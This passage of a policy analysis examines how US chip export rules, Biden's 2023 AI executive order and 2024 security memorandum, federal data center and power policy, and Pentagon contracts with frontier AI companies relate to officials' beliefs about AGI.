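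Krishnan saw the race differently, as a contest for the world market, and this view gave supporters of chip exports a positive reason to sell. On this view, the diffusion rule was a mistake because it restricted sales to dozens of potential customers. The view explains the H200 decision less well, since China was the customer least likely to keep buying American chips.

Trade and revenue explain more of what happened with China. Lutnick tied the H20 licenses to magnets, and Trump asked for 15% of the revenue from the H20 and 25% from the much better H200. Paying the Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. Meeks also raised a possible personal motive, noting that Nvidia's reported $25 million gift toward Trump's White House ballroom came months before the H200 approval. Huang told senators that he had made such a donation himself. The timing doesn't show that the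 gift influenced the decision.

Under the remote-access rule, a data center in Malaysia would need special permission to rent Alibaba the equivalent of 800 chips, even though the government had approved 75,000 for Alibaba in China. Fear that China will reach AGI first can't easily explain that difference, because Alibaba could train a model in either place. The government does get a share of the revenue from chips it licenses for China, and it can set conditions on them, but it gets nothing when a Malaysian company rents out its chips.

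Growing belief in AGI in Washington therefore did not lead to tighter chip controls in 2025, probably because the officials who held it most strongly had left office. The Biden White House issued the diffusion rule while Buchanan worked there, and Trump loosened the controls while taking advice from Sacks, who thought AGI was overhyped. This fits the view that belief in AGI affects policy when the people in charge hold it. But Trump also brought a trade war, an interest in making deals and a much closer relationship with Nvidia, and any of these could have led to the H200 sales even if Sacks had expected AGI by 2027.

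## Biden's 2023 executive order and 2024 national security memorandum on AI

The Biden officials who kept advanced chips from China also made domestic AI policy. If belief in near-term AGI makes officials cautious, the effect should be clearest in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and National Security Memorandum 25, which he signed on 24 October 2024. Sullivan and Buchanan were working for him when he signed both.

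### What AI companies had to report

The order dealt with many subjects, including workers' rights, privacy and visas for AI experts. What it mainly required of AI companies was information. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or meant to, had to tell the government:

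- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from attack
- who owned the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done to make it safer

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a large, general model that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to be. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which is a form of loss of control.

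It is hard to know before training whether a model will be that dangerous, so the order used the amount of computing in training as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order, so the reporting requirement was aimed at the next generation of models.

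Anyone with a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. That speed takes about 100,000 H100s, enough to reach the training threshold in about a month.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, as the legal basis for collecting information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reporting requirements permanent. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have amended the bureau's rules on industrial surveys. Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a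 summary by the law firm Steptoe. The bureau said that resistance to cyberattack and a low risk of misuse were essential to both national defense and American technological leadership. It had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

### What the duty could and could not stop

Through the reports, officials would learn of a large training run before it finished, and might learn that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They could then press the company to fix the problem or use whatever other legal powers they had.

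But the reporting duty would not have stopped a company from releasing a model the day after reporting that the model could deceive its testers and copy itself to other computers. Companies did not need the government's permission to train or release a model, and the order set no safety standard for models to meet.

The duty to report tests was also limited. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report test results for certain dangers, including self-replication, only if they had run such tests. For models with published weights, the order told the Commerce Department only to consult the public and make recommendations.

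The computing threshold was another weakness, because a model's size is not a reliable guide to how dangerous it is. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticized the threshold on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that tends to favor light regulation. Like the diffusion rule's threshold for model weights, it also failed to account for the gains that models such as o3 made by computing for longer before answering.

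### The memorandum

The order required Biden's advisers to prepare a memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work. The result, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also set out a strategy for frontier AI in general.

**American leadership.** Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security Departments to use all their legal powers to bring AI experts to the United States quickly. He also told his chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centers and their power supply, which a separate order addressed in January 2025. In the speech that launched the memo, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan said the country risked falling behind unless it added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power in the next few years.

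**Faster adoption.** The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 30 days to set up a working group to recommend ways to buy AI faster and help companies new to government contracts compete for them. Sullivan warned that America could have the best team and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field," so he wanted agencies to use the most advanced systems just after companies developed them.

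To protect the AI industry from spying, the 2024 memorandum required intelligence officials to find the points where foreign governments could most plausibly disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. It also required the committee that reviews foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to secret training techniques. According to Sullivan, the memorandum made threats to the AI industry a top-tier intelligence priority.

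The 2024 memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing office, 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to check whether the models could assist cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The NSA and the Energy Department were to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. All of this testing required the companies' consent. If the institute found a serious danger, it could tell the developer and recommend a remedy but could not block the release.

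**Forbidden uses.** The memo came with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which prohibited nine uses of AI by security agencies. For example, an agency could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
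- remove the human from steps critical to the president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Agencies also had to assess and test "high-impact" uses before going ahead, though they could seek waivers. These uses included malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that could make it spread by itself. The rules limited the government's use of AI, but developers could still build models capable of any of these things.

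### Classifying the provisions

| Provision | What is it for? | Whose AI development does it slow? | Does it bind American developers? | Does it set a lead aside for safety? | Does it address loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order: reports on training runs | Warning of dangerous models | American developers', slightly | Yes | Creates no lead | Yes |
| Order: reports on computing clusters | Knowing where compute is | Cluster owners', slightly | Yes, if they have a cluster | Creates no lead | No |
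| Order: reports on foreigners' training runs in American clouds | Detecting foreign cyber threats | Foreign developers', slightly | No, only cloud companies | No | No |
| Memo: talent, chips and data centers | Staying ahead | Nobody's | No | No | No |
| Memo: faster adoption | Military and intelligence advantage | Nobody's | No | No | No |
| Memo: protection from spying | Keeping rivals from copying | Foreign developers' | No | No | No |
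| Memo: tests of frontier models | Finding dangerous abilities | American developers', if they take part | No | Creates no lead | Yes |
| Framework: limits on agencies | Lawful and safe government use | Nobody's directly | No | Creates no lead | Partly |

Two of the eight provisions bind American developers, and both only require them to provide information. Two provisions address loss of control directly, and a third does so in part. The requirement to report training runs is the only provision that both binds developers and addresses loss of control. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classified the order as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies, and AGORA classified the memo the same way.

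The memo contained a mild version of the argument that a lead in AI gives the US time to make it safer. The White House said that American leadership would help like-minded countries reduce the risks of accidents and misuse and give priority to vital research. It also told agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, including how models work internally, but did not ask anyone to delay a model while that research caught up.

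### What the officials were trying to do

In his launch speech, Sullivan said that some experts expected AI capabilities to grow exponentially and build on themselves, perhaps "well within this decade", while others thought progress had slowed or soon would. He wanted the government to be ready for every possibility in between. He described the same planning assumption in 2025, after leaving office, so his later account matches what he said at the time.

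Sullivan then argued that safety rules would help agencies move faster. He said that officials who don't know whether a system is safe or legal will hesitate to use it, and that safety standards had let early railroads run faster trains. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official made the same argument about the nine prohibitions. Sullivan was speaking to military officers, who may have needed persuading that the rules wouldn't get in their way. But if he meant it, even the framework was partly intended to speed up the use of AI.

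In mid-2025, Sullivan summarized the memo on The Cognitive Revolution podcast almost entirely as a call to hurry. He said America led at the frontier but was behind in using AI for national security. He was wary of detailed rules because nobody knew where the technology was going or how soon, and he thought the government should prepare tools it could use when needed. He expected work on concrete risks such as cyberattacks to leave the government better able to handle existential ones.

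Buchanan later gave a similar account to ChinaTalk. He said that the memo was about a shift within AI, and that he wanted new commercial models used in classified military and intelligence work soon after their release. He compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany learned to use better. He said he was "deathly afraid" of America repeating Britain and France's mistake.

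Talking to Klein, Buchanan put more weight on safety. He said his team had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office, and he named the AI Safety Institute as one of the institutions the next administration could use. When Klein pressed him on how little the government had done to hold AI back, Buchanan answered that officials should understand what they are doing before they act. That answer is reasonable if there is time to learn, but less reassuring if AGI is two or three years away, since writing a law and setting up a regulator could take that long.

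### Did belief in AGI cause these policies?

Neither document mentions AGI. Fear of misuse explains much of the reporting requirement, but neither that fear nor competition with China easily explains why officials asked about self-replication, or about models that automate the development of other dangerous models. Someone in the administration was evidently worried about AI far more autonomous than the chatbots of 2023. This worry probably shaped what the government looked for, but it did not lead officials to restrict what companies could build.

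The Biden administration may have wanted to do more but lacked the power. The Defense Production Act gave it a way to collect information, but a general requirement to pass safety tests would probably have needed a new law. The 2023 order asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend how to regulate models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, including whether to require safety evaluations.

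A year later, the White House showed less sign of such an ambition. When a reporter on the press call asked about making companies' voluntary commitments binding, an official said that work with Congress was continuing but that the memo focused on the government's own commitments. In the memo, the White House told agencies to assess whether they needed new powers to promote investment in AI, but not whether they needed new powers to require tests.

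If the government became more cautious as AGI seemed closer, it should have asked more of developers in 2024 than in 2023, because AI had improved. The comparison is imperfect because Biden had ordered the memo to address national security agencies, not to set more rules for companies. Still, the two documents only weakly support the prediction that belief in near-term AGI leads to restraint. They fit better with officials wanting to learn about the dangers while keeping American AI ahead.

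### The critics and the repeal

Some critics thought Biden had asked too much of the AI industry, while others thought he was helping it race. The Center for Data Innovation criticized the reporting rule but liked the memo. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Castro (2024) praised the administration for taking the threat of losing the global AI race seriously. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, the analyst Hanna Dohmen also saw competition with China as part of the motive for the memo.

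The AI Now Institute, which accused both Biden and Trump of enabling a race to AGI, also objected to the push for adoption. On the press call, a Defense One reporter cited a new paper in which the institute warned that commercial AI tools invented facts and raised too many false alarms for national security work. An official replied that agencies would have to approve systems before using them and would start with pilots and experiments. Those steps may catch unreliable tools, but they do not address the institute's complaint about racing.

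It is hard to argue that the reporting requirement alone was overregulation, since it affected very few companies and did not restrict what they could build. A company might reasonably have feared that reporting would lead to licensing later. The argument that the memo contributed to the race is stronger, because three of its four main provisions for the AI industry and its government customers were about gaining or keeping an advantage.

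Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). A few days later, he ordered three advisers, including Sacks, to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

The memo lasted longer. Most of its deadlines fell after Biden left office, as the American Institute of Physics pointed out, so its effect depended largely on Trump. He kept it until June 2026, when he replaced it with his own memorandum and complained that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy". According to Small Wars Journal, the new memorandum kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped the requirements for several layers of review before deployment. The executive order's duty to report training runs, the only provision that both bound American developers and addressed loss of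 control, lasted less than fifteen months.

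## Federal support for data centers and their power supply

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden offered AI companies federal land for very large data centers if they accepted conditions, including tests of their models. The day before, his administration had issued the diffusion rule, which would have limited data centers abroad. By the end of July, Trump had scrapped both policies but kept offering the land, without Biden's conditions.

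Companies wanted federal help mainly because electricity was scarce. A data center for training frontier models can need a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In December 2024, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's electricity, and expected their share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. New power plants and transmission lines often take longer to build than data centers, so a company with enough money and chips may still have to wait for power.

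### Biden's offer of federal land

In *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each. Companies would compete to lease the sites for "frontier AI data centers", defined as those able to train a model that matched or beat the best of its time. The departments were to choose the winners by the end of June 2025. The target dates were January 2026 for starting construction and the end of 2027 for running at full capacity.

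Biden relied on the departments' existing powers to lease land, and they had to check that those powers covered each site. Developers would get land near high-voltage lines, staff assigned to their permits and help with connecting to the grid. They would build "all at private expense", according to the fact sheet with Biden's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order* (2025). As far as the law allowed, the leases would require a developer to:

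- buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour
- pay every cost of the project, including market rent for the land
- follow government security standards for protecting model weights and equipment
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on research and tests of models developed, run or stored at the site
- report its investors, and keep out any the departments considered a security risk
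- offer its models to the government for national security work at market prices or better

The agreement with the AI Safety Institute was a safety condition on the AI itself. It went further than Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which left testing voluntary, because a company would have had to sign it to get the land. It also covered models that a company had trained elsewhere and ran at the site. But a model didn't have to pass the tests, and a company could avoid them by building on private land. The clean-power condition might have slowed construction more than the testing did, but its purpose was to protect the climate and other electricity customers.

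Biden argued in a fact sheet that domestic data centers would help the United States "facilitate AI's safe and secure development" and keep powerful systems from adversaries. The argument has some merit, because a government can inspect a data center in Tennessee more easily than one in the Persian Gulf. But it depends on someone doing the inspections, and Trump revoked Biden's order before the Energy Department had asked for any bids.

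### The energy emergency and Stargate

Trump declared a national energy emergency under the National Emergencies Act on his first day back in office. *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025) directed agencies to use emergency procedures for permits affecting wetlands and endangered species, which could speed approval of gas pipelines and power plants. The declaration did not itself fund any plants or connect any data centers to the grid.

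E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* interpreted the order as a response to the needs of the technology industry and the armed forces. Trump wrote that America needed more energy "to power the next generation of technology", but he named neither AI nor China, and much of the order had little to do with either. For example, he asked for emergency waivers to sell gasoline with more ethanol all year, and he defined energy to include coal and oil but not wind or solar. When he renewed the emergency in January 2026, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026), he again listed manufacturing, transportation and agriculture among the reasons.

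Trump connected the emergency to AI the next day. He invited the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to the White House to announce Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. In his *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump promised to help "through emergency declarations, because we have an emergency", and to let the companies generate electricity at their own sites.

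Stargate was a private company, and its announcement included no federal money. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. The investors had not yet put in the $500 billion when the project was announced.

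The best-known American AI data center project evidently did not need Trump's help to get started. Larry Ellison of Oracle said at its announcement event with Trump that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. That work had therefore begun under Biden, without federal land or a declared energy emergency. OpenAI said in September 2025 that part of the site was running. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, did tell Trump at the event that the partners would not have decided to invest unless he had won, and Trump's help may have mattered more for later sites.

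### Faster permits from July 2025

On 23 July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, along with the power lines, power plants and chip factories that serve them. A project can qualify if it adds that much electricity demand, has $500 million committed to it, or protects national security, or if one of four departments chooses it.

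A developer with a qualifying project could expect several kinds of help:

- Agencies would create more exemptions from detailed environmental review for work that normally does little harm.
- The Environmental Protection Agency would change its rules on air, water and toxic waste to speed up permits, on private land as well as federal land.
- The government would study the effects of common construction work on endangered species once for the next ten years, rather than separately for each project.
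- The Interior, Energy and Defense Departments would offer land under existing laws.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to start a financial support program, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. If federal money made up less than half of a project's cost, agencies were to presume that the money alone didn't trigger an environmental review. The order was meant to speed up approval for developers, but it didn't grant any permits itself, since most of these steps needed further rules or decisions.

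The two presidents asked for very different things in return:

| | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applied | Mainly federal sites | Federal and private land |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | No clean-power condition |
| Protection of model weights | Required by lease | No condition |
| Tests of models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No condition |
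| Construction costs | Developer pays all | Federal support possible |

Trump's order sets no conditions on the AI that companies train or run in the data centers, though individual leases under Trump may still include security terms. The change from Biden's order to Trump's was a step away from caution, but a small one, because Biden's testing condition would have applied only to companies that chose federal land.

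Some federal money did go into power supply. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's electricity.

### What became of the federal sites

A day after Trump's order, the Department of Energy named four sites for data centers: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina, Idaho National Laboratory and a former uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky. All had been part of the government's nuclear program. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the effort "the next Manhattan Project", though private companies were supposed to pay for the data centers and own them.

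In September 2025 the government asked for proposals for the first three sites, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). It opened bidding for Paducah in November. The Department of Energy planned to judge the Paducah bids on technological readiness, finances and plans for getting permits, according to its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers*. By then the original schedule could not be met, because Biden's order called for developers to be ready to start building only weeks later.

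The largest deal was at Paducah, where in July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to build and run a data center campus and the power company NextEra to supply its electricity. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) put the investment at more than $100 billion, all of it private. The campus could draw up to 1.8 gigawatts, including about 1.2 for the computers, according to *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026). If it drew 1.8 gigawatts all year, it would use about 16 terawatt-hours, nearly a tenth of what all American data centers used in 2023.

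NextEra Energy (2026) noted that the companies had not yet signed the final contracts when they announced the deal. McCracken County's *PAEH Fact Sheet 7.28* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest opening date for the data center, but 2032 for the gas plant of up to 2 gigawatts that is supposed to power it. Batteries could be ready in 2028, but they only store electricity, so for up to four years the campus would have to get most of its power from somewhere else, probably the regional grid. The gas plant would also have failed Biden's clean-power condition unless NextEra captured nearly all of its carbon dioxide.

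Oak Ridge did worse. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio and was not accepting the private proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge.

RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared 31 possible sites, including military bases, Energy Department land and private sites. Almost none of the federal sites had enough existing generation for a one-gigawatt data center. The report estimated that supplying the energy would cost about as much as building the data center. If so, free or cheap land solves only a small part of a developer's problem.

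The government also hoped to use nuclear power. Companies had tested four small reactors for the first time by 4 July 2026, and on 1 December the Energy Department said it would draft agreements with Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah for nuclear campuses that might include data centers. None of the agreements was final, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). The campuses are mainly meant to make, reprocess and dispose of nuclear fuel, so any data centers there would not open soon.

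### Old power plants, grid connections and the Genesis Mission

Wright also tried to keep existing plants open. In May 2025 he ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before its owner planned to close it. He used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order plants to run for up to 90 days at a time in an emergency. He renewed the order repeatedly and later issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado.

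The orders kept electricity available that the grid would otherwise have lost, but they didn't connect any data centers to the grid. Electricity customers, not the Treasury, paid the cost. In July 2025 the department published a study that assumed data centers would add about 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030, and used the study to argue against closing plants. The expected demand gave Wright a new reason to keep coal plants open, but Trump had wanted to save the coal industry since his first term.

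In October 2025 Wright required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity, to consider a rule on grid connections for customers that need more than 20 megawatts. The law that created his department gave him that power. He asked the commission to act by the end of April 2026. Under his proposal, data centers could connect faster if they brought their own generation or agreed to cut their use when the grid was short of power. They would also pay for the grid upgrades they needed. The rule could matter more to developers than federal land because it would also apply to private sites, but faster connections don't produce more electricity. State regulators objected that states had traditionally decided how customers connect.

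The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered on 24 November 2025, mainly concerns the government's own computers. He told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI systems could help with research, and to have the platform working on at least one problem within 270 days. He used his ordinary authority over the department, so the work depended on money from Congress. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists 15 federal agencies as participants. Companies could contribute chips and models, but the order did not give them land or power for their own data centers.

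### Local and state resistance

Just Security noted that some communities were already fighting data centers over their water and electricity use when Trump announced Stargate. By July 2026, officials wanted to use federal land for data centers both to speed up AI and to overcome growing local resistance, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a summary of press coverage by an association of environmental journalists.

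Federal land helps with this because cities and counties generally can't apply their zoning rules to it. States still have some authority over the electricity. The Department of Energy acknowledged that the power contract for Paducah needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator. Idaho Governor Brad Little supports nuclear development but said he would defend the aquifer beneath the proposed nuclear campus. Boise State Public Radio also quoted Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had "no confidence" in the Energy Department's oversight of its hurried nuclear program.

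Even Texas, where Stargate began, passed a law in June 2025 that lets the grid operator respond to power shortages by cutting off new data centers that use 75 megawatts or more.

Federal approval may also make local conflicts worse. In a RAND workshop, 14 participants from government and industry worked through an imaginary dispute at an approved federal site. They found that protests, lawsuits and fights over infrastructure could grow into a security crisis that threatened the project. The workshop can't show how likely that is, but it suggests that treating a data center as a security project doesn't end local opposition.

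Higher electricity bills are a common complaint about data centers, and on this issue Trump partly returned to Biden's position. In March 2026 he hosted a meeting on a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", according to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026). The pledge commits developers not to raise other customers' electricity rates. Biden would have put a similar promise into leases, where the government could enforce it.

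This resistance slows AI if it delays data centers, even though none of it was about loss of control. Local objections to water use may therefore have done more to slow American AI than any federal safety measure in these orders.

### AGI, China and the other motives

It was the companies' leaders who invoked AGI when Stargate was announced. Son told the audience that "AGI is coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. Sam Altman was pleased "for AGI to get built here". Both were raising enormous sums for data centers, and the prospect of AGI helped justify the expense. Trump thanked Son and asked Altman what AI would do for medicine. His own reasons were jobs, investment and keeping the technology in America. "China is a competitor, and others are competitors," he said.

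In their data center orders, neither Biden nor Trump gave AGI as the reason. Biden wrote of "powerful future systems" and of competitors who were already racing to lead in AI, without naming China in his statement of purpose. When Trump signed his order in July 2025, he promised "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", according to CIO Dive. David Sacks told reporters the same day that he wanted the United States to win a global competition, and two weeks later he called AGI overhyped.

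By late 2026 the White House was using a more dramatic name for AI. Its website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a "race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". The rest of the sentence comes almost word for word from the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

Biden's order more plausibly reflects a belief in near-term AGI than Trump's does. Buchanan, who expected AGI soon, was still in the White House when Biden signed it. The order's design also fits that belief, because it called for data centers that could train the best models in the world and set a goal of having them at full capacity by the end of 2027. Trump's order treats all sufficiently large data centers the same, whether they train frontier models or run an existing chatbot.

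Company lobbying could also explain Biden's design. In September 2024 White House officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies to discuss electricity for data centers, and set up a task force on the subject. The companies were already planning gigawatt-scale sites for the next few years, so officials could have taken the size and dates from those plans. Belief in AGI could still have influenced the design, since the companies' plans depended partly on that belief.

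Energy politics explains much of Trump's approach. Solar panels and batteries are often the fastest new source of electricity, so a president who cared only about reaching AGI first would probably have included them in the energy emergency. Trump could answer that data centers need power day and night, which gas and nuclear plants supply more reliably. But he had campaigned for oil, gas and coal long before data centers needed them.

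Jobs are a weaker reason for federal support than politicians made them sound. The Energy Department expected the Paducah project to create about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $167 million invested. The jobs still matter to Kentucky's politicians, and the construction work would last for years.

The dates fit less well with a race to near-term AGI. A campus that reaches full size in 2032 would be too late to help develop AGI by 2028, although it could help run the resulting systems. The delay may reflect how long gas turbines and power lines take to build, rather than what officials believed. Still, the federal program at Paducah looks more like long-term industrial policy than an emergency effort to develop AGI before China does. Belief in AGI probably influenced the size and urgency of Biden's plan, but Trump's support for data centers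 can be explained without that belief.

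## Frontier AI companies' defense and intelligence contracts

The US government was becoming a customer of AI companies while it helped them find land and power. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta still prohibited military use of their models, and Google had pledged not to build AI for weapons. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all had Pentagon contracts. In 2026, the Pentagon tried to shut Anthropic out of defense work because the company would not give up its last two limits on military use.

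### How the companies loosened their rules

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The company said the old wording had left unclear whether it could do useful national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

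Meta followed on 4 November 2024, when it said that American defense and intelligence agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, could use Llama, its family of models with published weights. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta may have wanted to show that published weights helped the United States as well as China. It gave the model away, so it was not seeking license fees.

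Three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic said it would offer its Claude models to intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir, a data analysis company, and Amazon's cloud. In December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on systems that detect and stop hostile drones. A system that shoots down drones is a weapon by most definitions, so OpenAI's remaining ban on weapons evidently allowed defensive ones.

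On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge after thousands of employees protested against its work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon. Google now argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Meta and Anduril had also pointed to competition over AI when they announced their plans.

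### The contracts of 2025

On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a one-year contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for both combat and office work. On 14 July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million; Anthropic's was for two years. The Pentagon included xAI even though the company had apologized days earlier for antisemitic posts by its chatbot, Grok.

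The four contracts could pay up to $800 million in total, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's. Even the full $800 million would be about 0.1 percent of one year's defense budget.

The Pentagon said it wanted the companies' help to keep its advantage over adversaries, and it was especially interested in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This continued the policy in Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which told agencies to buy frontier models faster. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*.

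### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which by then called itself the Department of War. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

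The strategy was a racing policy that, unlike most, acknowledged a risk from the AI itself but put speed first. Hegseth may have meant ordinary mistakes rather than loss of control, but his instruction covers both.

One section of the strategy promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" about responsible AI instead of "Utopian Idealism". That section required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", so a company could no longer set stricter limits than the law did.

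### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon about such limits. In fall 2025 they had discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans had been in its terms from the beginning, and the Pentagon had still given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

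Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It considered Claude too unreliable to be used in combat without human control, given how serious a mistake could be. That objection could disappear as models improve. Its objection to surveillance was that the law had not kept up with AI. For example, agencies can buy data about Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into a profile of almost anyone. If current law permits this profiling, a promise to use Claude lawfully doesn't prevent it.

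The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and the military, not a company, should decide how to fight. When Hegseth met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained more broadly that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

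Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. He said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to a limit. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, or change or switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems.

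The dispute escalated quickly:

- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatens to label it a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits.
- 26 February: Amodei publicly refuses.
- 27 February: Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth says that no military contractor may do any business with the company.
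- 3 March: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The government normally uses the label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.
- 9 March: Anthropic sues in California and Washington, D.C.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Officials seem to have wanted Claude badly, but on their own terms, and to have used the designation partly as pressure.

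### Two courts, two rulings

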